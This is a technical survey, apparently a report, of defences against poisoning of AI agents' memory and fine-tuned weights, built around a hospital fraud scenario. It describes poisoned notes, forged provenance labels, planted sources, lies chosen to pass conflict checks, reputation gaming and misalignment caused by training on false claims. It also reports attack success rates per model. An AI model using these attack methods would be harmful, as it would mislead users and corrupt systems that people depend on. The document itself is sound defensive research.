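A poisoned note was among the candidates in all 150 trials. The attack succeeded 65.3 percent of the time without a defence and 5.3 percent with SMSR. Every tag was valid, so the whole reduction came from the vote. For three of the 15 questions, the model resisted the claim even without a defence because the claim was implausible.

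The signing service can't prevent this because it receives only the finished note, with no record of what the agent read before writing it. If the hospital's agent copies the fraudster's account number into a note, the service will sign the note, since a valid tag shows only that a note came through the agent's normal writing route.

The service could also sign the note's origin label, as MemLineage does, so that an intruder couldn't change "untrusted email" to "user". The software still has to assign the right label first, so the service depends on the same source tracking as Louck's gate.

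### Scores for channels and contributors

Fixed labels treat all untrusted notes alike. Some designs use a numerical score instead, so that weak evidence can still count for something.

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tests a memory that keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a company uses. Each new statement changes these probabilities according to its reliability. At first Singh estimated reliability from the wording, but this was easy to exploit. False statements that began with "Confirmed" scored 0.96 on average, while hesitant ones scored 0.25. Singh therefore limited the score by the channel:

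reliability = min(provenance score, content score)

Hesitant wording can lower a statement's score, but confident wording can't raise it above its channel's limit. In a simulation, four trusted statements established a fact, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false ones through a channel with a limit of 0.2. None of the attacks succeeded. A memory that followed the majority gave the false answer every time once there were ten false statements.

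Repetition didn't help because of how each statement changes the odds. When a fact has two possible values, a statement with reliability r multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r / (1 − r). At r = 0.2 the multiplier is 1/4, so each repetition makes the false value less likely. At r = 0.5 it is 1, so the statement has no effect. Singh found that the defence began to fail when the channel's limit was above about 0.55. The same formula gives a threshold of 1/n for a fact with n possible values, so an attacker who can introduce extra values may be able to lower the threshold.

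The rule treats a true correction from a low-scoring channel the same way as an attack. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a limit of 0.3, the memory's accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent. The defence also failed completely when a trusted tool passed on the false statements, unless their low score went with them. Singh set the channel scores by hand and simulated the tracking of scores through tools rather than building it.

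*Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses provenance to help decide what a small device should remember. The system scores each note by estimating its usefulness, subtracting the harm it might do, and dividing the result by the note's size. The harm estimate includes a provenance term, which depends on the note's origin, how often the note has reinforced itself across sessions, and whether it resembles an instruction. With four poisoned notes, attacks on a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 75 percent of the time when the device kept everything and never when it used the full score. Removing only the provenance term brought the rate back to 75 percent.

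Wu and colleagues also let the attacker forge the origin label, so that poisoned notes looked like the device's own. With 15 poisoned notes, attacks succeeded up to 30 percent of the time. The other parts of the score probably provided the remaining protection. An HMAC on the origin label would stop an outsider from forging it, but it would not stop an attacker who gets the device to write the note itself.

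Scores can also apply to contributors. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, gives each agent that writes to a shared memory a reputation:

trust = α / (α + β)

Good behaviour increases α and bad behaviour increases β. In the tests, agents started with α = 2 and β = 1, which gives a trust score of 0.67. The system stops an agent from writing or deleting once its score falls below 0.3. After 200 simulated operations, honest agents scored 0.945 on average, and an agent that had added poison from the start scored 0.048.

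An attacker can build up a good reputation before doing harm. In another simulation, an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began to add contradictory notes. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough for a block. Bhardwaj counts this as a successful defence, but the block comes late. If each of the next 100 operations was harmful and counted equally, about three quarters of them would have been in the memory before the score reached 0.3. In Sharma's trials, a single false note was usually enough for an attack to succeed.

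Reputation scores also work only if the system recognises bad notes, for instance because they contradict earlier ones. If anyone can register, a blocked attacker can start again under a new name with a score of 0.67. The scores can limit persistent abuse, but they do little to stop the first harmful note from a trusted contributor.

### Asking the user to confirm a value

Louck's gate prompts the user when trusted sources can't settle the matter. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes user confirmation the only way for untrusted text to become trusted. It uses two models, one of which plans and acts but never receives untrusted text. The other can read that text but has no tools, and it gives the first model only a reference to what it finds, such as "item 7".

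If the hospital's agent tries to pay into the account that item 7 refers to, the gate shows the manager the exact account number, the original request and the source. Once the manager approves the number, the agent can read it and use it with the payment tool.

Jiang and colleagues proved two properties of this design and checked the core of the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics:

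- Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either one that the user typed or one that the user approved, character for character, for that tool.
- If the user's input and everything shown at the gate are the same in two runs, the agent behaves the same way in both, whatever the hidden text contains. The proof treats any random choices in the two runs as identical.

A poisoned note can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays. The proofs don't cover a user who approves the wrong thing. An approval also has no expiry date and isn't tied to one purpose, so once the manager has approved the account number for one invoice, the agent can use it for later payments without asking. Louck's single-use approvals are safer, but the agent has to ask the user more often.

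The researchers tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks in which a poisoned email makes an agent send out private data in a later session. Without a defence, up to 80 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and type of memory. PerMIT reduced this to between 0 and 10 percent even with a gate that approved everything, so much of the protection came from keeping the text away from the acting model. When a language model decided what the gate approved, no attack succeeded, although each configuration was tested with only about 20 attacks. Gates run by language models also rejected 8 to 32 percent of harmless requests.

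Users can share their approvals to reduce the number of questions they are asked. After ten people endorse an entry for a particular tool, others can use the entry without confirming it themselves. Suppose an attacker controls two of the ten accounts and each honest reviewer spots a poisoned entry 60 percent of the time. The chance that the other eight reviewers all miss it is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07 percent.

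A panel of 31 users decides disputed entries, so that one hostile user can't get good ones deleted. An attacker has about a 0.83 percent chance of getting a poisoned entry past this panel, which accounts for most of the total risk of about 0.9 percent per attempt. Requiring more endorsements would therefore hardly reduce the total. In simulations, the risk was higher when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, which is likely if they all rely on the same model. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing reduced the number of approvals each person had to make by 38 percent.

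### Showing the model a label or enforcing it

Showing the model each note's label and relying on it to behave sensibly requires far fewer resources. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, six of the seven models given accurate labels took unauthorised actions in less than 2 percent of cases, but GPT-5.4 mini still did so in 33.1 percent. A general warning that memories might be unreliable was no substitute for labels, because it roughly halved authorised actions as well as unauthorised ones.

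In November 2026, Motwani compared visible labels with enforcement on the same office tasks. For each model, the attacker planted 150 false items, such as a wrong bank account for a supplier, in outside documents. Under enforcement, software outside the model blocked any action that relied on an untrusted note until the simulated user, who wrongly approved a planted value one time in ten, confirmed it.

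| Model | Attack success, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Much of the difference in the undefended results came from which items the models saved. Llama saved every planted item. The other five models saved few items with blunt wording, such as "Ignore the earlier setting", but most of these models saved many more when the same kind of claim was in plain language.

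When a model could see both a trusted and an untrusted note and used one of them, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. When the models had only an untrusted note and were asked to carry out an action, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Gemini used the note in none of 566 cases, while GPT-6.1 Terra used it in 145 of 214 and Llama in 347 of 349.

A company that relies on visible labels therefore has to test its own model, and retest it after every update. Enforcement doesn't depend on the model's caution, but it can fail if the user approves an attack. Every successful attack on Llama under enforcement got through because the simulated user approved it. When that user approved half of the planted values, the attack success rate rose to 15 percent. It stayed at zero for the three models that never tried to use untrusted notes, because the user had nothing to approve.

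### What enforcement costs when nobody attacks

Louck counted only legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed, and found that the gate allowed all of them. Motwani also counted requests involving facts that came only from outside documents, and found that 86 percent of requests were completed without the user.

All six models reached the same figure because of how Motwani designed the tasks. Each run had 105 requests with a known right answer and 15 legitimate outside facts. The agent had to involve the user once for each fact, or 15 times in 105 requests, which is 14 percent. After that, the system treated the fact as the user's own statement. The number of interruptions therefore depends on how many different outside facts an agent uses, not on how often it uses each one. A hospital that pays the same 50 suppliers every month would soon get few questions, while one that constantly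 deals with new suppliers would keep getting them.

Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Gemini asked the user for the missing detail. Llama always tried to go ahead, so the gate asked the user for confirmation about ten times per 100 requests. Confirming a displayed value is probably less work than looking one up, but it is also easier to do carelessly.

The cautious models needed to involve the user less often with enforcement than with labels alone. With labels alone, they completed only 70 to 75 percent of requests without involving the user, because merging trusted and untrusted notes made them repeat their questions. In both versions, untrusted notes expired after 20 sessions, which limited how long a planted note could stay in memory but also deleted some legitimate facts.

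Motwani's attacks used fixed texts that did not adapt to the defence, and the simulated user always knew the right answer when a model asked for it. A real manager might look up the glove manufacturer's account number in the fraudster's email and type it in. The gate would then treat the number as the manager's own statement and allow the payment.

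## Admission rules for changes to the weights

The hospital can delete a fraudster's account number from its agent's memory, but it can't delete a false claim from the model's weights in the same way, because training spreads the claim across weights that also encode everything else the model learned. The claim can also affect any later answer, even when the model retrieves no documents.

Suppose the hospital trains an adapter every night on statements from the day's notices and staff messages, so that its assistant knows new rules without searching for them. In June the regulator lowers a drug's maximum dose from 40 milligrams to 20. On the same day someone sends a message that gives the maximum as 400. The hospital wants the adapter to learn the regulator's limit, not the one in the message.

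### Damage that a direct question misses

The hospital could ask the assistant about doses after every update, but correct answers would not prove that the update was harmless. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They compared these with models given the same training with the true capitals.

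In a game, a simple program then had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. In direct tests, the poisoned models preferred the false capital at least 95 percent of the time. In the game, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the poisoned models than with the truthful ones. But it chose the right capital 3.3 to 26.4 points less often, so some of the new errors were cities that nobody had planted.

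Correcting the facts did not always repair the decisions. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained the model on the true capitals after false statements had replaced the true ones. The model then preferred the right capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons, but the program's accuracy in the game was 10.8 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy was 88.4 percent with a model that had received the same correction without being poisoned first. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7 percent. These results come from a few runs with one model, so they show that this can happen but not that it usually does.

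Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which falsely said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires, and 183 people had faced legal action of some kind. The trained models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers included the number 183, so an auditor who searched for that number would have missed more than half of them.

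### Checking claims before training

Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tested several checks that could keep lies out of an adapter. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from 2024. They invented 120 people and gave each a birthplace, profession, language, instrument and sport. They took 400 true facts from these details, none of which the model could have known.

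The stream also contained 171 lies, which made up 30 percent of it. Half gave false details about the invented people, and the other half, called "known-fact lies", contradicted real facts the model had already learned. Each claim appeared twice, and the model trained in batches of 16.

The simplest check was surprise, which some recent methods use to decide what is worth learning. It measures how improbable the model finds a claim:

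surprise = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i)

Here n is the number of tokens in the claimed answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the text before it. The system trained on a claim if the claim's surprise was above 1.0, which corresponds to an average probability below about 37 percent per token.

A check based on surprise finds new information, but it also lets in lies about familiar subjects. If a model has learned that a maximum dose is 40 milligrams, a claim of 400 scores as very surprising. With surprise as the only check, the model absorbed 99 to 100 percent of lies about known facts and 68 to 86 percent of lies about invented people, depending on how many lies were in the stream. Choosing the same number of claims at random let in the same proportion of lies overall, and the model absorbed fewer of the lies about known facts (89 percent). Feng and colleagues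 found a related weakness in models that learn during a chat. A detector based on improbable text missed every successful attack on one model, while a classifier that screened users' messages flagged every attack sequence.

The next check was a judge, a second model that had to approve each surprising claim. With a perfect judge, the system learned 86 percent of the new facts and hardly any lies. Metales and Grabenheinrich then simulated judges that were right 60 to 90 percent of the time and repeated the same mistake whenever they saw the same claim. The system learned nearly every lie the judge approved and very few others. The system is therefore about as safe as its judge is accurate, and an attacker will look for claims the judge gets wrong.

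The researchers had expected a regression test to help most. After each batch, it checks whether the model still answers questions about 200 unrelated facts correctly. If the test finds damage, the system restores the previous adapter. With a judge that was right 70 percent of the time, the system undid about half the batches. Lies made up 14.7 percent of the claims the model learned with the test and 15.3 percent without it, while the share of new facts learned fell from 67 percent without the test to 40 percent with it. The test discarded true and false claims together, because a lie about one fact barely changes the answers to questions about others.

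Other experiments support this explanation. Tian and Rizoiu gave one poisoned model a broad exam of about 14,000 questions, and it scored only 0.31 percentage points lower than the model given matching truthful training. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) found that repeated training on plausible misinformation reversed specific facts without a general collapse in performance. A hospital that runs only its usual tests after an update would probably release a model that had learned a false dose.

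Metales and Grabenheinrich's last automatic check compares a claim with what the original model, before any updates, would have answered:

conflict = surprise of the claim − surprise of the model's own answer

The system held back a claim if the difference was 6 or more, meaning the claim's tokens were on average about 400 times less probable than those of the model's own answer. The check has to use the original model, because in a pilot with the updated model it held back 46 percent of true claims. The adapter had become overconfident about patterns it had just learned.

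On a fresh set of claims, the check held back 76 percent of lies about known facts and 27 percent of true new facts. It was no better than chance at recognising lies about invented people, because the model had learned nothing that those lies could contradict. Measuring the model's confidence in its own answer, without using the claim, worked equally well. The check therefore mostly detects that a claim concerns something the model has already learned.

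An attacker with a copy of the model can use the same check to choose lies that pass. Only 23 percent of the known-fact lies passed, but an attacker who submits only those gets past both the conflict check and a real judge more than four times as often. The check is still useful because, when placed before the judge, it cut judge calls by 43 percent. However, about 180 claims per run were left waiting for a review whose cost the researchers did not measure.

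### True corrections that look like lies

The regulator's new limit of 20 milligrams contradicts the model's knowledge just as the false limit of 400 does. To test such cases, Metales and Grabenheinrich added 100 legitimate updates, which reported facts that had changed in the world of the experiment. The conflict check held back these updates about as often as it held back false claims about facts the model had already learned.

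They therefore added a source route. If a trusted source states the same value as a claim that the conflict check has held back, the system learns the claim without asking the judge. In the hospital, the source could be the regulator's signed notice. The following results are for a simulated judge that was right 90 percent of the time, with sources for half the claims:

| Checks after surprise | Legitimate updates learned | New facts learned | Known-fact lies believed | Lies per 1,000 learned claims |
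|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 90% | 81% | 18% | 44 |
| Judge and conflict check | 24% | 60% | 7% | 32 |
| Judge, conflict check and source route | 62% | 72% | 9% | 24 |

The conflict check blocked about three quarters of the legitimate updates, and the source route recovered roughly half of those. When every true claim had a source, the model learned 98 percent of the updates. The route let in no lies, but only because the experiment assumed that no trusted source supported one. It didn't remove any lies either, so the proportion of lies among the claims the model learned fell from 32 to 24 percent only because the model learned more true claims.

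Models that learned most of the updates also forgot more of the old facts that nobody had tried to change, by about five percentage points. The pattern was similar in two 3-billion-parameter models, one from a different developer.

### Planted sources and stubborn judges

Metales and Grabenheinrich then let the attacker plant matching sources. When 10 percent of the known-fact lies had a planted source, the source route admitted four lies per run, and the rate rose from 23 to 35 lies per 1,000 learned claims. At 30 percent, the route admitted 18 lies per run and the rate rose to 65. The judge alone had a rate of 41 in the same runs. The extra checks made the system worse in this case because claims with planted sources never reached the judge, which would have rejected most of these lies.

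When 30 percent of the sourced updates came with a source that still gave the old value, no lies got in, but the share of updates learned fell from 63 to 48 percent. The hospital's source route therefore needs the sequence numbers and expiry dates of a signed collection as well as a valid signature.

The simulated judges were equally likely to accept a lie and reject a truth. Real ones turned out to be much stricter. Metales and Grabenheinrich tested phi4, a model with 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion:

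| Claim shown to the judge | Accepted by phi4 | Accepted by Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| New fact, source supplied | 99% | 65% |
| New fact, no source | 0% | 0% |
| Genuine update, source supplied | 30% | 40% |
| Genuine update, no source | 4% | 1% |
| Lie that contradicts a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Both judges' instructions stated that any source they received was correct. They still rejected most sourced updates, apparently because the updates contradicted what the judges had learned in training. Such a judge might well keep to 40 milligrams even if the hospital showed it the regulator's notice. This is a good reason to let sourced claims bypass the judge. With this bypass, the share of updates learned rose from 19 to 47 percent with phi4 and from 23 to 46 percent with Llama.

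Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, was similarly cautious in a test without updates. It approved about 1 percent of the lies but rejected almost every true claim that had no source. None of these judges is a current leading model, and a newer one might follow the source more often. The adapters were small and the claims very short, so the exact rates may not carry over to a hospital.

### Training a model to state what it does not believe

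Another possible drawback of the source route is that it trains the model on exactly the claims that contradict its existing knowledge. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that such training can affect behaviour on unrelated subjects. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematics problems and then asked it questions unrelated to mathematics. An automated grader judged 4 percent of its replies misaligned (harmful or otherwise contrary to what a safe assistant should say) after training on slightly wrong answers, and over 60 percent after training on the most obviously wrong ones.

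In a test closer to a real update, the researchers then chose 12 recent events whose outcomes the model already knew and trained it on a false outcome for each. One set of examples came from a model instructed to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. Another came from a description of a world in which the false outcome was true, including its consequences. All the trained models stated the false outcome. The more strongly a model's internal activity still favoured the true outcome, the more misaligned its answers were on other subjects. For 11 of the 12 events, the examples based on a described world caused less misalignment than those that only asserted the false outcome.

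A safety classifier missed the problem, flagging at most 2.2 percent of the examples in any of these sets, because a false election result or sports score contains nothing harmful. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model that has learned the old fact cannot distinguish a true update from a false one, but they did not test true updates that contradicted what the model had learned. Until someone does, the hospital would be wise to train on the regulator's full notice, including its reasons for lowering the dose, instead of on a single sentence giving the new dose. It should also test the updated model on subjects unrelated to medicine.

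### Whether models can learn which sources to trust

All these checks happen outside the model. It would be simpler if the hospital could label every training document with its source and leave the model to learn more from good sources than from bad ones. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) found early evidence that training can produce this behaviour.

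In one experiment, researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Question-and-answer pairs gave facts about the alias, such as that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as source tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

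The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions. It answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. If it had treated the tags alike, it should have learned both sets equally well. Nobody had told the model what the tags meant or rewarded it for treating new definitions differently.

The differences were small and the data was artificial. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition agreed with the answers, so an attacker who obtained the reliable tag would have gained from its reputation. In one test, the model also learned more from definitions with a new tag than from those with the reliable one. The hospital therefore can't assume that a model will learn less from an unknown source than from a trusted one.

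Later work with more realistic documents found little effect of this kind. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true. One version of the documents cited well-known people and institutions, another cited invented ones, and a third cited nobody. The model believed the claim about equally in each case. The researchers counted a claim as believed if the model used it in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represented true statements.

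Models distinguish between sources when they read documents in a prompt, but not reliably. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that 13 models ranked types of sources in much the same order of credibility, but that repeating a claim from low-credibility sources could reverse their preference for more credible ones. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), how much models changed their opinions depended more on a source's popularity than on its reliability, although neither had much effect. When the models rated each source first, their changes of opinion correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but at only 0.09 with the sources' measured reliability, so inaccurate ratings were a large part of the problem.

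Telling a model how reliable a source is may not be enough either. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with advice from a predictor. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt said that the predictor was right 0 percent of the time, which should have led them to avoid it. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model fully kept the content of an unreliable source out of a summary, even when told to ignore it.

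Developers can also train a model to trust a particular part of its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model on documents about some 10,000 false facts, with the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. For safety tests, they wanted a way to make models believe false things without using many resources. Given a new false fact in the tag, the trained model answered simple questions as if the fact were its own knowledge 86 percent of the time, up from 9 percent before training.

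A hospital could use such a tag for verified facts, but anyone who could write in the tag could plant a false fact. The software would have to fill the tag only after checking a signature, and remove any copy of the tag from incoming documents. The method also worked less well for events after the model's original training data ended, and most updates concern such events. A hospital would also usually prefer an answer that names the regulator's notice to one that presents the dose as common knowledge.

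### Training on documents labelled false

Warning a model that a document is false may work better than naming its source, but mainly for absurd claims. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. In another version, they added a list of the false statements. Both warnings reduced belief in absurd claims, such as a changed law of gravity, but had little or no effect on plausible ones, such as a false account of a recent event or a subtle technical error.

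The model could recognise the warning, and it easily identified the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy. But training rewards a model for predicting every word of a document, including the false sentences, and a warning at the top does not change that. A more conspicuous warning, that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan", worked no better.

One label did keep the model from believing false claims. In chat-style training examples, the researchers gave the model the claims, said they were false and told it to pretend they were true. When that instruction was absent after training, the model no longer acted as if the claims were true. This worked less well with ordinary documents. It may also be fragile, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found the most misalignment when they trained on answers from a model given similar instructions but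 removed those instructions from the examples. A cleaning program that strips labels could make the same change to labelled training data.

These results come from heavy exposure. Slocum and colleagues normally used 40,000 documents for each false claim, and belief began to appear between 2,000 and 10,000. A hospital that adds one labelled document to a large training set would probably see a much smaller effect. But the number needed depends on the training method. With replay, the adapters in Metales and Grabenheinrich's tests learned claims that appeared only twice in the stream.

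Training on labelled falsehoods can help if the model learns to reject them rather than repeat them. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) paired 1,611 false claims with corrections from fact-checkers and mixed them with about 30,000 true question-and-answer pairs. They trained four models to respond to the false claims with the corrections. On average, the models then rejected 76 percent of 200 other false claims, up from 46 percent. A model whose false training claims were all about health rejected 84 percent of new false claims about health but 62 percent of those about politics.

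The comparison was with the original models rather than with models trained only on the true pairs, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training. Even so, rejection rose with the proportion of corrected falsehoods. The method also requires someone to know that a claim is false and write a correction, so it could teach the hospital's assistant to reject a dose of 400 milligrams only after staff have spotted the mistake.

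### Withhold, label or retrieve

The hospital should therefore not rely on labels when training on most documents of doubtful origin. It can keep a claim without a trusted source out of the weights until someone confirms it. This delays some true information, but Metales and Grabenheinrich consider the delay less harmful than training on a lie. A label makes sense when the training example also contains a correction and the model learns to give that correction.

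The new dose limit belongs in the retrieval store, even though the hospital trusts the regulator. Metales and Grabenheinrich recommend retrieval as the safer default for facts that change often, that users need to trace to a document, or that someone may have to remove. They reserve the weights for stable facts that a model uses constantly and for systems that can't use retrieval. C3 AI's type system, which retrieval alone handled badly, is one example.

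The experiments did not include a retrieval system running on the same stream of claims, so they do not show how much safer or more accurate one would have been. They do show a practical weakness of storing facts in weights. With a perfect judge, the model recalled 86 percent of new facts in the wording it had learned but only 62 percent in other wordings. A doctor might phrase a question about the dose in many ways, and a search can return the same notice for all of them.

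A retrieval store still needs its own admission rules. The model might also ignore a correct document, as phi4 and Llama 3.2 did when they rejected sourced updates, so the hospital should test whether its assistant gives the limit in the notice when the model originally learned a different one.

Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest keeping new claims in an erasable memory with a record of their origin, and training the model on them only after enough independent sources have confirmed them. Ten websites that copied the same press release would count as one source. Metales and Grabenheinrich have not tested this proposal, and it would work only if the hospital could trace each confirmation back far enough to recognise the copies.

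## Proving which documents an update used, and removing the bad ones

The hospital can choose the training documents and sign a manifest that lists them. Suppose it sends them every evening to a contractor, which trains the adapter overnight and returns it signed. The hospital can check that it sent the right documents and that the adapter came from the contractor, but neither check shows that the adapter resulted from training on those documents alone. A contractor employee could have added 250 poisoned examples, or an intruder could have edited the adapter before the contractor signed it, and both signatures would still be valid.

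Examining the finished adapter, which consists of millions of numbers, won't show the hospital which documents it was trained on. Membership inference tests try to tell from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a given document. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), these tests can't reliably confirm it or rule it out. The hospital therefore needs evidence from the training itself.

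### Repeating the training

The simplest evidence is a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the training. In a method called proof of learning, the contractor saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and the documents in each batch. An auditor loads one saved version, repeats the training steps that follow and compares the result with the next saved version.

As with recomputed embeddings, the two results rarely match exactly, so the auditor has to allow a small difference, and a dishonest contractor can try to hide a change within it. The contractor could also invent a plausible history after training, but this is harder if they have to publish hashes of the manifest, the starting weights and the random seed before training begins.

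Auditors often repeat only a sample of the training steps to save time, but they can then miss an attack that needs only a few documents. With batches of 64, an attacker could fit 250 poisoned examples into four steps. An auditor who repeats a random 10 percent of steps would have about a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) of missing all four. Akgül and colleagues report detecting more than 99 percent of deviations within two rounds by checking 10 percent of the steps of 200 simulated participants, but an attack confined to four steps would be much harder to catch.

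A related method, proof of training data, relies on a model usually being a little better at predicting text it has just trained on. The auditor checks whether each saved version shows this improvement on the documents in its latest batches. This can expose a contractor that left out a document it claims to have used, such as the regulator's correction. It is much less useful for finding an extra document, because the auditor doesn't know what text to test.

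For a small nightly adapter, the hospital could repeat the whole run, which would roughly double the compute used for training. The auditor needs access to the documents and the starting weights, so this doesn't work if the staff messages are confidential or the contractor keeps its model secret.

### Training on secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. When the program starts, the processor hashes its code. It can then sign a statement with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. For the nightly adapter, a useful statement would have this form:

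attestation = Sign(chip's key, [H(program), H(manifest), H(starting weights), H(new adapter)])

The hospital checks that the first hash belongs to a training program it has reviewed. That program must check every file against the manifest and load only those that match. If the attestation covers only the code, it shows that the contractor ran the right program but not which documents the program read.

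This adds far less overhead than a mathematical proof of the same calculation. Akgül and colleagues measured an overhead of 3 to 6 percent, but their protected area held only the program that selects documents and records the training. The main calculations took place outside it, so the figure doesn't show how much overhead protecting the entire run would add.

The hospital also has to trust the manufacturer and the chip. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas by measuring timing, power use or memory traffic. A contractor has the machine in its own building, which makes such attacks easier. Someone who obtained the chip's signing key could produce a valid attestation for any adapter.

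### Proving every training step

A zero-knowledge proof lets the contractor show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. An auditor could check the nightly update without seeing the staff messages or the model's weights, and without having to trust a chip. Akgül and colleagues give the most detailed description of the process.

Before training, the contractor commits to its inputs by publishing values that fix them without revealing them. These values include a hash h₀ of the starting weights, a hash of the training settings, and the root of a Merkle tree over the documents. Each leaf covers a document's text, source, licence and processing history.

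The contractor then proves for each step t that

- every document in the batch belongs to the committed tree
- the program calculated the model's errors and the resulting changes to the adapter correctly
- applying these changes to the weights with hash hₜ gives the weights with hash hₜ₊₁

The first condition keeps out documents that the hospital didn't approve, but a contractor could still satisfy it while never selecting some of the approved ones, such as the regulator's correction. The hospital can prevent this by requiring a public random seed, which lets anyone work out which documents belong in each batch. If the selection has to stay secret, the contractor can prove membership without naming the documents, which added about 6 percent to the proving time.

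One training step of a large model involves trillions of multiplications, so the auditor needs a way to check them without repeating them. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents the tables of numbers as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree on at most d values of a variable, so if the auditor compares them at a value chosen at random from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities, a false result has almost no chance of passing. For functions in a language model that are not made up of additions and multiplications, the contractor proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of 65,536 entries.

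A run with 10,000 steps would produce 10,000 proofs. Kaizen, the system that Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) describe in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, combines them as training proceeds. Each new proof shows that the latest step was done correctly and that the previous proof was valid. The auditor therefore has to check only the last proof, which does not grow with the number of steps.

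### What the published systems prove

The four best-known designs for this purpose differ in what they prove as well as in speed:

| System | What it proves | Model tested | Proving time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every step of training on a committed dataset | Image network with 10 million weights | 22 minutes per step, 16 examples | 1.36 MB for the whole run |
| VeriLoRA | Each step of LoRA training | Language models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 4.6 to 13.4 minutes per step, one example | 136 to 233 MB of commitments, plus the proofs |
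| ZKPROV | A signed dataset record and a correctly calculated weight difference | Language model with 8 billion weights | 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, or 122 seconds elsewhere in the paper | None given |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Every step of LoRA training on approved documents | Adapters of rank 8 and 16 | 17 to 31 seconds per step, 64 examples | 4.1 to 5.7 MB for the whole run |

The VeriLoRA figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *zkLoRA* (2025), and include the time to make the commitments, which took longer than the proofs. If the hospital trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 examples, one per step, a single high-end GPU would need almost 39 hours to prove one night's work. The contractor could divide the job among several GPUs, but the proofs would still take far more computation than the training. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that if a system proves every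 training step, the work grows in proportion to the number of steps. Checking the proofs is much quicker, taking under four seconds per step for VeriLoRA and about a tenth of a second for an entire Kaizen run.

Proving time also depends heavily on the type of network and proof. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needed less than a second per step for an eight-layer network about the same size as Kaizen's but with a different structure.

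ZKPROV is fast because it leaves out the training. In the design by Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, an authority signs a record of a dataset, and the model's provider commits to the difference between the old and new weights, ΔW. The provider then multiplies ΔW by a vector v, whose values depend on secret numbers from the provider's commitments to the record and its signature:

B = ⟨ΔW, v⟩

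The provider proves that the signature is valid, that ΔW is the new weights minus the old ones, and that B is correct. None of these proofs shows that training on the dataset produced ΔW. The contractor could obtain the hospital's signed record, train on something else, calculate B from the resulting weights and pass every check. According to the paper's abstract, users can verify which dataset a model trained on, but the protocol doesn't let them do this. The timings are also doubtful, because the paper gives the same three pairs of figures for models with 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets.

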